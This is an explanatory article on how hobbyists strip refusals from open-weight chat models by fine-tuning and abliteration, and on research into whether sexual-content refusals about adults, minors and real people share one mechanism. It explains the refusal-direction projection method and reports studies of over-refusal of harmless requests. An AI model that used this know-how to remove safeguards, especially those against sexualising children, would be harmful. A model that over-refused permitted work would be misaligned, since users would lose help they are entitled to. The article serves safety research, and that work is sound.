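# What uncensored and abliterated language models show about how separable sexual-content refusals are

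## Sexual-content refusals and the two ways they are removed

Most companies that release chat models train them to refuse some or all requests for sexual material. Some of these companies also publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine its replies. Anyone with suitable hardware can change those numbers. Since 2023 hobbyists have done so to remove the refusals, either by training the model further or by editing the weights directly. Many of them want erotic fiction about adults. But the original model also refused to write sexual content about children and about real people who had not agreed to it, and only testing can show whether those refusals have been removed too. The results are evidence about whether training gives a model one general tendency to refuse or several separate ones, and about how closely any of them depends on the model's internal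 representation of harm.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A refusal is a response that declines a request, with or without a reason. A language model does not refuse requests at first. During pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next word in a large body of text, and the resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, including the opening of a love scene. The developer can limit what the model learns at this stage by leaving material out. OpenAI, for example, removes child sexual abuse material from its training data and says this is meant to prevent the model from ever developing the ability to produce it. Lacking an ability is different from refusing to use it, so removing a model's refusals does not add abilities it lacks.

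Developers add refusals after pretraining, by fine-tuning the base model on example conversations in which an assistant answers most requests and politely declines others. Often they follow this with preference optimisation, in which people or another model compare two replies to the same request and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families. They list the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning, and the Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 models as aligned by preference optimisation. Before the researchers altered them, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests in the test set.

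Uniform behaviour of this kind is weak evidence of what the model has learned. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists training in which a model gives the right outputs for unintended reasons as one reason why the company's models depart from their intended behaviour. A model that declines a sexual request may be responding to the harm in it, to a few explicit words, or to a loose resemblance to other requests it learned to decline, and the refusal reads the same in each case.

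Commercial services add safeguards outside the model. In November 2026, OpenAI began removing ChatGPT conversations flagged for sexualising children and suspending the user for 24 hours, according to Kumari in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Downloaded weights don't include these safeguards, so someone who runs a model at home encounters only the refusals it learned in training.

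### Three kinds of request under one rule

The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's 2024 document on how its models should behave, had a single rule against "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. A rule that broad covers sexual fiction about consenting adults, sexual content about minors, and sexual content about identifiable people who have not consented, and the reasons for restricting each differ a good deal.

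Sexual fiction about adults causes no obvious injury to a third party, so a company that declines to provide it is mostly deciding what sort of product to sell. OpenAI's record shows that the line can move. In early 2025 it rewrote the Model Spec so that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited", as Wilkins quotes it in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, erotica moved to a tier of sensitive content that the model may produce in appropriate contexts. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an "adult mode" for verified adults, but the plan stalled. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* relays a Financial Times report of objections about unhealthy attachment to chatbots and the exposure of minors to sexual material. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects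 before making a product decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Meanwhile, its competitor xAI was already offering a "Spicy" mode in its Grok chatbot.

Sexual content about minors is different because it involves harm to people other than the user. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* forbids developers to use its services to sexualise anyone under 18 and refers them to the criminal law on child sexual abuse and exploitation. Kumari describes warnings that sexualising children does harm even when the material is AI-generated. OpenAI calls a limit that neither users nor developers can lift a "hard rule", as opposed to a default, which they can override.

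Sexual content about a real person who has not agreed to it harms that person, who may face humiliation or harassment even if nobody believes the material. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". In the best-known recent case, Grok users flooded the social network X with images in which real people, some of them minors, had been digitally undressed. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that this led to bans in some regions and forced xAI to make changes. Written material lacks photographic realism, but the person depicted can object to it for much the same reasons.

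Requests of different kinds may differ only in a single fact, such as a character's age or whether a named character is a real person. To refuse one kind and answer another, a model has to detect that fact. This seems especially hard for real people, because a request doesn't reliably show whether the person consented, and a private individual's name looks like any invented name. Refusals about real people are therefore probably less consistent than refusals about minors, even before anyone alters the model.

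### Removal by further training

An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security firm 10a Labs of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, found that hobbyists most often alter Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. About 41% of the entries it found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Release is also hard to reverse, because other users repackage each altered model 2.4 times on average, and those copies remain if the site removes the original.

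A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further on a smaller dataset. Role-play fine-tunes are made for interactive fiction in which the user and the model each play a character, and the fiction often includes sex between adults. This training can remove refusals even if the maker doesn't intend it to. The characters in the training scenes stay in the story, so a model trained on thousands of these scenes becomes less likely to break character to refuse. If its refusals about minors also weaken, the loss may have spread from adult fiction to a subject absent from the new data, or the data may have included sexual content about minors. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened unless the maker documents the dataset.

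To make uncensored fine-tunes, hobbyists from 2023 onwards took existing collections of chat transcripts, deleted the exchanges in which the assistant declined or moralised, and trained models on what was left. This filtering typically depends on the wording of the reply, not the subject of the request, so it removes refusals to write sexual content about a child along with refusals to write a swear word. If the starting model is a base model, it has no refusal training to undo, whereas a chat model does, and the new training has to overcome it. Refusals that remain in a fine-tuned chat model may therefore be left over from its original training, but those in a fine-tuned base model must come from somewhere else, such as refusals that the filter missed.

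The practice spread quickly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates the rise in new uncensored models on Hugging Face to April 2023.

### Removal by editing the weights

Abliteration removes refusals without training examples. It edits a model's weights so that the model can no longer represent a refusal direction in its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes a request. The method comes from experiments by Arditi and colleagues, who compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. In each of the 13 models they studied, they found a single direction along which the two averages differed and which also controlled refusal. When they erased that direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga,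 saying that yoga could be dangerous. They then showed that a permanent change to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs.

Qwen 7B fulfilled 7% of 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark before the edit and 79% after it. For Llama-2 7B, the share rose from zero to only 23% with the default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but to 80% without that prompt. Some refusals therefore remained even in the original experiments, and their number depended on the test conditions. The harmful requests used to find the direction came from general collections covering many kinds of wrongdoing, so any effect on sexual refusals in particular depends on how far a general edit extends to them.

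10a Labs reports that for more than a year abliteration required a working knowledge of model internals, until a new program automated it in November 2025. The program accounted for none of the new uncensored models in October, 55.5% in November and 54% in early 2026. Average monthly output rose from about 89 models over the preceding 22 months to about 338 over the following four and a half. A language model sorted the listings without human checks, and 21% of the original models carried no sign of the method used. The shares are therefore approximate, but the growth is too large for this to matter much.

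The two methods yield different kinds of evidence. Fine-tuning can teach new material while it removes refusals, so a fluent erotic scene from a role-play model may reflect what its maker added. Abliteration adds no training examples, so the original model could very likely have written anything the abliterated version writes. Some producers combine the methods or merge several altered models, and in those cases the label "uncensored" doesn't reliably indicate how the model was changed.

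### Separable from what?

People often describe refusals as separable from the rest of a model, which can mean at least three things. One is that someone can remove the refusals and leave the model's abilities, such as writing and reasoning, intact. Arditi and colleagues say their edit has minimal effect on other capabilities. Ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, given before and after the edit, can check this.

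One kind of refusal is separable from a model's other refusals if it can be removed without removing the others. Testing this requires comparing refusals by category, with adult fiction, sexual content involving minors, and sexual content involving real people counted separately. Tests of a model's abilities don't measure it.

Refusals are separable from the model's recognition of harm if the altered model still recognizes a request as harmful while answering it. A researcher can test this by asking the model to classify the request, or by looking in its activations for a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model treats a request as harmful, separately from whether it refuses. If an altered model complied with every request but still classified them all correctly, the edit would have removed the link between recognizing harm and refusing without removing the recognition.

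### Counting what survives

The loss of refusals is selective when they disappear in one category but remain in another, and wholesale when they disappear in all categories together. The invented figures below give refusals per 100 requests before and after an alteration, and the share retained (the second number divided by the first).

| Invented case | Adult fiction | Share retained | Content about minors | Share retained |
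|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective loss | 60 → 6 | 10% | 98 → 90 | 92% |
| Wholesale loss | 60 → 6 | 10% | 98 → 8 | 8% |
| Hardly any loss | 7 → 6 | 86% | 98 → 90 | 92% |

The top and bottom rows end at the same rates, 6 and 90, but in the bottom row the original model already wrote adult fiction freely, and the alteration barely changed refusals in either category. Someone who tested only the altered models would find the same wide gap in both and might wrongly conclude that the refusal about minors had withstood removal in both. Only the share retained shows the difference, and calculating it requires testing the unmodified model with the same requests.

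The share of refusals retained can also mislead, because the same cut in odds lowers a refusal rate near 100% proportionally less than a moderate one. Suppose an alteration cuts the odds of refusal by the same factor in every category. For adult fiction, the odds fall from 60:40 to 6:94, a factor of about 23.5. The same cut applied to odds of 98:2 leaves about 68 refusals in 100. The alteration would thus retain 10% of refusals in one category and 69% in the other, even though the mechanism was the same. The 90 in the top row is well above 68 and would still need another explanation, whereas a result of 70 would not.

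Refusals are also hard to count. Arditi and colleagues scored them by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and had a separate model judge whether each answer was unsafe, since a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still not supply what the user wanted. Pooled refusal rates are a bigger problem because they don't show which requests a model refused. One commercial service commissioned an uncensored model with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%, which would be 22 refusals in a test of 1,000 requests. If 22 of those requests concerned minors, a model that refused only those would get the same score as one that refused 22 at random.

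## Refusal rates of unmodified models

Unmodified chat models differ widely in how often they refuse sexual requests. In one 2026 test, models refused an average of about 91% of requests about sexual crimes, 77% of those about the sexual exploitation of children, and 71% of those for sexual content in general. It's odd that the rate for child exploitation wasn't the highest, since OpenAI's rules, for example, prohibit sexual content about minors outright. This is partly because of how the researchers built the test.

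### Rates by kind of request

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 200 harmful requests, running four of the models both with and without a reasoning mode. Of the requests, 132 came from the refusal benchmark *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) and 68 from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 sorted them into 14 categories, including sexual content (25 requests), child sexual exploitation (25), and sex-related crimes such as trafficking and assault (16, though the published percentages fit 18 better). GPT-5.5 judged whether each reply delivered what the user had asked for, and its verdicts matched those of human judges on 95 of 100 replies.

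The table gives the percentage of requests that each model did not fulfil in standard mode. Of the replies that did not fulfil the request, 90% contained an explicit refusal, and the rest failed to deliver without saying so.

| Model | Sexual content | Sex-related crimes | Child sexual exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 94 | 92 |
| GPT-5.3 | 84 | 94 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 80 | 100 | 92 |
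| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 94 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 81 | 46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 68 | 93 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 94 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 89 | 88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56 | 89 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48 | 83 | 60 |

Child sexual exploitation ranked ninth of the 14 categories by refusal rate, behind privacy and intellectual property. A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model wrote abusive material. At least one request in the category was for help finding such material online. A classifier assigned the requests to categories, and a model that answers a harmless request mislabelled as exploitation counts as having complied. Such labels are debatable. Llama Guard 3 classified only 353 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests as unsafe, although Xie and colleagues had chosen or written all of them as potentially unsafe.

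The percentages also leave out requests that a provider's own filter blocked before the model could reply, 19 each for Gemini and Grok. If many of these concerned children, 46% and 62% understate how often those services turn users away. Leaving out blocked requests is right for downloaded weights, which come without the filter, and the Llama and Qwen models had none.

With 25 requests in a category, one reply changes the refusal rate by four percentage points. An observed rate of 88% is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 96%, so most differences between neighbouring models in the table could be due to chance. The difference between the Llama and Qwen families on child exploitation is easier to trust because it appears at both model sizes.

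That difference matters for altered models because hobbyists often start from these two families. For example, an altered model that refuses 14 of the 25 requests about child exploitation would have kept nearly all of its original refusals if it was made from Qwen3-32B, which refused 15. It would have lost roughly two-fifths of them if it was made from Llama 3.1 8B, which refused about 23.

The gap between refusal rates for child exploitation and general sexual content also varies by model. It is widest for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, which refuses 60% of child exploitation requests and 40% of general sexual ones. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 show no gap, and Gemini and Grok refuse general sexual requests slightly more often. None of the 14 categories covers sexual content about real people, which most refusal benchmarks also omit. Such a request could be classified under privacy, defamation,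 sexual content or sex-related crimes.

### Adult requests of rising explicitness

The category "sexual content" can cover anything from flirtation to graphic description, and developers draw the line at different points. In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) tested four commercial models in April and May 2025, all of which now have successors. Lai gave each model 20 role-play requests involving an adult partner, five at each of four levels of explicitness, and scored the replies from 0 for a complete refusal to 4 for explicit sexual description. The study also included eight educational questions, on topics such as safe sex and consent, but did not score them on this scale.

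Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests in nearly the same words, including one to plan a romantic date. GPT-4o wrote romantic scenes but became more guarded as the requests became more explicit. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied fully at the two lowest levels, gave mixed replies at the third and refused everything at the fourth. DeepSeek-V3 was erratic, and some of its replies promised to keep things respectful but then supplied sexual description. The scoring was also inconsistent in at least one case, where Lai quotes a DeepSeek reply as an example of explicit engagement but gives it a score of 1, which stands for a polite refusal.

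Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all of Lai's requests, but in a newer test, Li and colleagues found that it refused 80% of requests for sexual content. Many of Lai's requests began by asking the model to play the user's girlfriend, which may have been enough to cause a refusal regardless of what followed. A baseline refusal rate therefore depends on the set of requests as well as the model.

The newer figures show no shared trend towards permissiveness. The refusal rate for sexual content rose from 76% for GPT-4o to 84% for GPT-5.3, and fell from 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a change of about two requests in each case.

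### The effect of wording

SORRY-Bench measures how far refusals depend on phrasing. Xie and colleagues wrote or collected ten requests on each of 44 topics, then reworded every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspelling, persuasive appeals, other languages and ciphers. They counted a reply as fulfilment if it contained substantial help and as refusal if it didn't, regardless of whether it opened with an apology or "Sure". Across more than 50 models, the rewording changed fulfilment rates considerably.

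Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, repeated the exercise on four models with a 45-topic edition. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests and 23% of the reworded ones. The rate fell from 56% to 19% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 66% to 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1. It fell least for the reasoning model o4-mini, from 94% to 75%. These drops probably overstate how much rewording weakens refusals, because Mittal's first-stage classifier counted any substantial reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. A model that misread a cipher and wrote something irrelevant would therefore count as having complied, whereas under the SORRY-Bench definition it would count as having refused.

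Mittal also asked each model to state its policy on every topic and compared that policy with its behaviour. The two matched relatively well for sexual violence and child exploitation. DeepSeek's stated policy on sexual violence was to refuse without exception, so for that model a good match means frequent refusal. This is some evidence that models refuse more consistently on these subjects than on, say, religious persuasion, where DeepSeek's stated policy was also to refuse everything but it wrote all ten pieces. However, no topic still matched perfectly once the reworded requests were included, and Mittal hand-checked the topic labels only for the five worst-matching topics.

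### Why some refusals are firmer

A model that refuses sexual requests about minors more consistently than those about adults may be responding to the harm or only to certain words, as with any refusal. It may also have been trained on more examples of such refusals, which could teach it to respond to either one.

The number of training examples seems unlikely to fully explain how reliably models refuse. Xie and colleagues found that ten earlier safety datasets contained a disproportionate number of requests for sexual content and rather few about self-harm. If developers' private training data had the same imbalance, and if the number of examples alone determined reliability, models should refuse sexual content more reliably than self-harm. But in the test by Li and colleagues, models refused 91% of requests about suicide and self-harm and a smaller share of requests for sexual content.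 This is weak evidence, since nobody outside the companies knows what the private data contain.

The wording of a refusal doesn't settle whether the model understood the request. About 70% of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected gave an ethical reason. Claude Opus 4.6 answered one request about child abuse material by recommending a helpline for people struggling with attraction to children, so it had at least identified the subject. But a model could learn to attach that recommendation to certain words, just as it can learn a stock apology. Llama 3.1 8B gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, yet it was among the models that most consistently refused requests about child exploitation.

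Over-refusal, in which a model declines an acceptable request, is more informative. For example, a teacher might find a sexual message about a pupil and ask a model to describe a screenshot of it for a report to the school's child-protection officer. The words are alarming, but the request serves to protect the child. A model that refuses such material because of the harm to children has good reason to help her, perhaps without repeating the worst of the text, while a model that reacts to the words will refuse.

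*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 1,200 harmful instructions turned into pictures of plain text, 100 in each of 12 categories. The user asked only for a description of the image. In nearly every model family, refusals were strongest for child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Within the GPT-5 family, refusals reached 7% for child exploitation and 25% for self-harm, but were close to zero for privacy. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the harmful images, with little difference between categories.

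The researchers made a harmless version of each harmful image by replacing the offending words. In one published example, they changed an abusive question about a child into a question about supporting a child. GPT-4.1 refused 0.6% of the harmless images, about seven out of 1,200. Even if all seven were in the child category, it still described more than 90% of the images there. The word "child" alone is therefore unlikely to cause these refusals, although a combination of sexual and child-related words could.

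Refusals of the harmful images are harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues accept that repeating abusive text can spread it, so a model that declines isn't clearly wrong. They also found that GPT-4.1 sometimes mistook the instruction in the picture for the user's request, so it may have recognised the harm correctly but misunderstood what the user was asking. But adding visual noise behind the text raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%, though the noise changed neither the words nor the harm. The researchers suspect that the model had been shown noisy images in its safety training. If so, it refused partly because the new images resembled those examples.

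Written requests avoid the confusion over pictures. Mittal also tested the four models on requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound toxic. o4-mini refused all of these, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 87%, more than the 66% it refused of the plainly harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Mittal gives the size of the OR-Bench set as 1,319 in one place and 1,974 in another, so some of the requests may have been harmful. Even if the extra 655 were harmful and DeepSeek refused them all, it would still have refused about 80% of the other 1,319.

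Refusals this indiscriminate suggest a reaction to how a request sounds, but they may not come from the models' weights. Mittal accessed all four models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and counted requests blocked by Azure's content filter as refusals. The results also pool many subjects, so they don't show whether models refuse child-protection questions as readily as they refuse requests for abuse.

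## Whether refusals in different categories share one mechanism

Refusal rates alone can't be used to tell whether one internal process produces all of a model's refusals. Experiments on models' activations suggest that models represent different harms differently, but that their refusals depend largely on shared components. If so, an edit that removes refusals of adult fiction will usually also weaken refusals of sexual content about minors, though not necessarily by the same amount. None of the experiments tests this prediction directly, since none reports separate results for sexual content about minors.

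### The refusal direction

Each list of numbers in a model's activations marks a point in a space, much as three numbers mark a point in a room. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the space has 3,584 dimensions. To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues averaged the points for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first:

*r* = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

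The result is an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. Projecting the arrow out of a point *x* means subtracting the part of *x* that lies along it:

*x′* = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

Here *r̂* is the arrow scaled to length one, and *r̂* · *x* is the distance of *x* along it. The subtraction makes that distance zero and leaves *x* unchanged in every direction perpendicular to the arrow.

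Erasing the direction in the 13 models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, removed most refusals of 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. Adding it caused new refusals on a set of 100 everyday instructions. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

This claim is weaker than it may sound. A direction can be necessary for refusal without being the only necessary part, and the second test doesn't rule out other directions that would also cause refusal. The results pool all 100 harmful requests. If ten of them had been sexual and a model had kept refusing all ten, its overall refusal rate would still have dropped to about 10%. The researchers also chose each model's direction from many candidates by how well it worked on a mixed set of harmful requests, which favours a direction common to many kinds of harm over one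 specific to a single kind.

One of their published examples involves a real person, though not sexual content. Llama-3 8B declined to write a defamatory article about a US president's supposed heroin addiction, saying that it couldn't defame "any individual". With the direction removed, it wrote the article. So at least one refusal that protects a real person depended on the general refusal direction.

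### An example with three coordinates

Suppose a model's activations had only three coordinates: the strength of its tendency to refuse, the presence of a sexual theme, and the presence of a child. A request for adult fiction that the model declines is at (3, 2, 0), and a sexual request involving a child is at (5, 2, 4). Setting the first coordinate to zero moves them to (0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4). The model no longer refuses either request, but its activations still contain the information that distinguishes them, in the third coordinate.

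If the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1.5, and an imperfect edit removes only 60% of that coordinate, its value falls from 3 to 1.2 for the adult fiction and from 5 to 2 for the request involving a child. The edited model writes the adult fiction but still refuses the request involving a child, even though both refusals depend on the same coordinate. A selective loss of refusals therefore doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate, because it can also happen when a single mechanism responds more strongly to one kind of request and the edit only partly removes it.

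A direction found by subtracting averages is unlikely to line up neatly with a single coordinate. The two requests average (4, 2, 2). If the harmless requests are about cooking and travel and average (0, 0, 0), the direction is (4, 2, 2), which mixes refusal with both themes. Projecting it out moves the requests to roughly (0.3, 0.7, −1.3) and (−0.3, −0.7, 1.3). This nearly removes the tendency to refuse and leaves the two points well apart, but it also changes the subject-matter coordinates.

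### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The example assumes that a model represents the subject of a request separately from its tendency to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat software inserts a few fixed markers after the user's request to show where it ends and the reply begins. When the researchers left these markers out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Some of the refusal therefore seems to form only after the model has processed the whole request.

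They then compared activations at the last word of the request with activations after the markers. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last word, the activations for these harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, and likewise for the harmless ones. After the markers, the activations for the answered requests resembled those for other answered requests, and likewise for the refused ones. So the activations mostly reflect harm at the first position and refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

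To test whether the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, the researchers took harmless requests, such as one about turning off the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". It tended to answer with words like "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction to its activations, but still tended to answer "No" when they added the refusal direction.

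The "Certainly" result is good evidence, because a direction that only caused refusals wouldn't produce it. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is both the correct answer and a way to refuse. The model would answer "No" whether the refusal direction didn't affect its judgement or just made the word more likely.

Training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its representation of harmfulness. This corresponds to the point (0, 2, 4) in the invented example, where the refusal is gone but the information about the request remains. This result leaves open how well the model understands harm.

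The harmfulness directions also differed between risk categories, while the refusal directions for those categories were more alike. The simplest interpretation is that a model represents harm in several ways, which all lead to much the same refusal. If so, an edit aimed at that shared refusal would affect every category.

### Different directions, similar effects

Refusals look less uniform when a wider range of cases is considered. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some categories concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others covered requests that lacked essential information, asked for something the model can't do, or treated the model as a person.

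The researchers measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma the cosines were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to angles of about 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were close to right angles. These directions are clearly distinct but related, since two random directions in 3,584 dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Some of the similarity probably comes from the design. For ten of the 11 categories, the researchers subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless requests, so those ten directions have nearly the same baseline.

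This may be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are alike. Their categories all involved some risk, whereas many of the lowest similarities here are probably between refusals to help with a crime and replies that a question makes no sense. Joad and colleagues found that refusals based on safety or content policy formed one cluster, and refusals based on missing information or ability formed another.

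Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 100 requests that called for a refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that each model refused half of each group without intervention. With a direction added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests that called for a refusal and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The results for Llama and Qwen were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests was weaker. In Qwen, it produced refusal rates of only about 50%.

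When a model refuses almost everything, differences between the directions can't show up in its refusal rate. But the researchers report the same trade-off at lower strengths, with refusals of harmless requests rising along with the rest, although the directions for missing information and ability took effect somewhat more gradually. The directions differed most in the wording of the refusals they produced. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals about not being human, and the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

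Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect on wording in Gemma 2 9B. They compared requests about drugs and weapons with questions about the model's own instructions, such as its system prompt. The directions for the two categories had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. When the researchers added the direction for harmful content while the model was answering questions about itself, it mostly continued to refuse, but expressions of danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens (words or word fragments). Random directions of the same strength produced a rate of only 1.1 to 2.2. The angle between two refusal directions may therefore partly reflect a difference in the wording of the upcoming response, as well as in the reason for refusing.

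Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a common source of the 11 directions. These autoencoders are separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features shared across the refusal categories and a larger set found in only one or a few. Adding a category's ten most relevant features made the models refuse more, while adding randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. On this account, the directions are different mixtures of many of the same features.

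### Removing one kind of refusal

Adding a direction shows what can cause a refusal, but the relevant test for altered models is removing one. The categories behave more independently when someone removes a direction than when someone adds one.

Khindkar and Povarova suppressed 250 features in Gemma that were associated with harmful content. Refusals of requests about drugs and weapons fell from 100% to 55%, while refusals to answer questions about the model itself stayed at 100%. When they instead suppressed 250 features associated with questions about the model, refusals to answer those questions fell from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%. Suppressing randomly chosen features made no difference.

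This is the clearest selective reduction in any of these experiments, but it's small and partial. Each category had only 10 to 20 test requests, and many of the refusals that disappeared in the second test had turned into evasions. When a language model scored how far each reply complied, there was little change in what Gemma disclosed about itself. The separation also weakened late in the network, where suppressing the harmful-content features made Gemma somewhat more compliant with questions about itself too. Khindkar and Povarova favour the view that two distinct mechanisms produce the refusals, but the late overlap also fits two mechanisms that share a final stage.

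Requests for weapon-making instructions and requests to reveal a system prompt also have little subject matter in common, whereas adult fiction and sexual content about minors share a theme. A model could easily separate the first pair without separating the second.

Joad and colleagues also found that removing one category's direction often left the model refusing requests in the others. On a mixed test, removing the direction for general safety requests turned 14% of refusals into answers in Llama, 12.5% in Qwen and 2% in Gemma. For the direction for help with crime, the figures were 39%, 48% and 14%. For a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, they were 70%, 87% and 81%.

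If all 11 directions had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, roughly the typical value in Gemma, removing one would leave 75% of the push towards refusal along each of the others. Removing their average would leave only about 45% along each of the 11. If the directions were all at right angles, removing the average would leave 91%, probably too much for most refusals to disappear. The strong effect of the mixed direction is therefore evidence that the refusals overlap, even though no single category's direction captures all of the overlap.

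The mixture may also explain why Arditi and colleagues could remove most refusals with one direction. They computed it from a general mix of harmful requests, so it was already roughly an average of them. A direction computed only from refusals of adult fiction might leave many more refusals of other kinds in place.

Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while about 30% to 50% of refusals survived for requests that were unclear, impossible, or addressed to the model as a person. The collapse is hard to reconcile with the mixed test, where only 2% to 14% of refusals were converted, unless that test contained few safety requests. The survival of the other refusals is the more useful finding, because the researchers had chosen safety requests that the unmodified model refused, and almost any disruption would lower a refusal rate that starts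 so high.

### Comparing requests on the same subject

The usual refusal direction carries some information about subject matter because the harmful and harmless requests are about different subjects. One remedy is to compare requests on the same subject. In the three-coordinate example, suppose the harmless requests involved the same themes in an acceptable way and averaged (0, 2, 2). Subtracting this from the harmful average, (4, 2, 2), gives (4, 0, 0), a direction that contains only refusal. Projecting it out should remove the refusals and leave the themes unchanged.

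Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried this on Qwen 3.5 2B and found the opposite. Petrov sorted 481 harmful requests into nine categories, one of them sexual content, and matched each category with harmless requests on the same subject. The harmless requests for sexual content were about consensual romantic fiction, relationship advice and reproductive health. In a small test, directions from the usual unmatched comparison could eliminate all ten refusals, while directions from the matched comparison never eliminated more than one.

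Petrov attributes the failure to the small size of the difference that remained after matching canceled the difference in subject. It was about a tenth as large, supposedly too small to affect the model. But in the formula that Arditi and colleagues use, a vector's length has no effect, so a short vector should work as well as a long one if it points the right way. The matched directions don't seem to have been very different from the unmatched ones either. Petrov estimates that the matched directions captured 60% of the difference between refused and answered requests on the same subject, compared with 69% for the unmatched ones. The failure may therefore have more to do with this implementation than with how the model refuses.

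The usual direction may work partly because it contains information about the request's subject. Removing it would then also remove some of what distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, and the separation in the invented example would be too optimistic. Petrov calls the subject component inert but doesn't remove it on its own to check. The study's ten test requests covered nine categories, so at most two can have been sexual, which is too few to show whether sexual refusals behave differently from the rest.

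### Strengthening one kind of refusal

If refusals in different categories share components, strengthening one kind should strengthen others. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tests this in the most detail and is the only one of these studies to report figures for sexual content as a category. It covers six Llama and Gemma models and five categories: crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. For each category, the researchers identified the components that seemed to matter most for refusal, then changed only those, usually less than 5% of the model's parameters, to make the model refuse more.

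They tested the edited models on SORRY-Bench, the refusal benchmark with ten requests per topic. The table gives the percentage of requests that Gemma 3 4B refused before any edit and after each of the five edits.

| Requests tested | No edit | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 63.9 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Hate | 78 | 94 | 94 | 96 | 90 | 100 |
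| Health advice | 10 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Legal advice | 40 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Sexual content | 55 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 95 |

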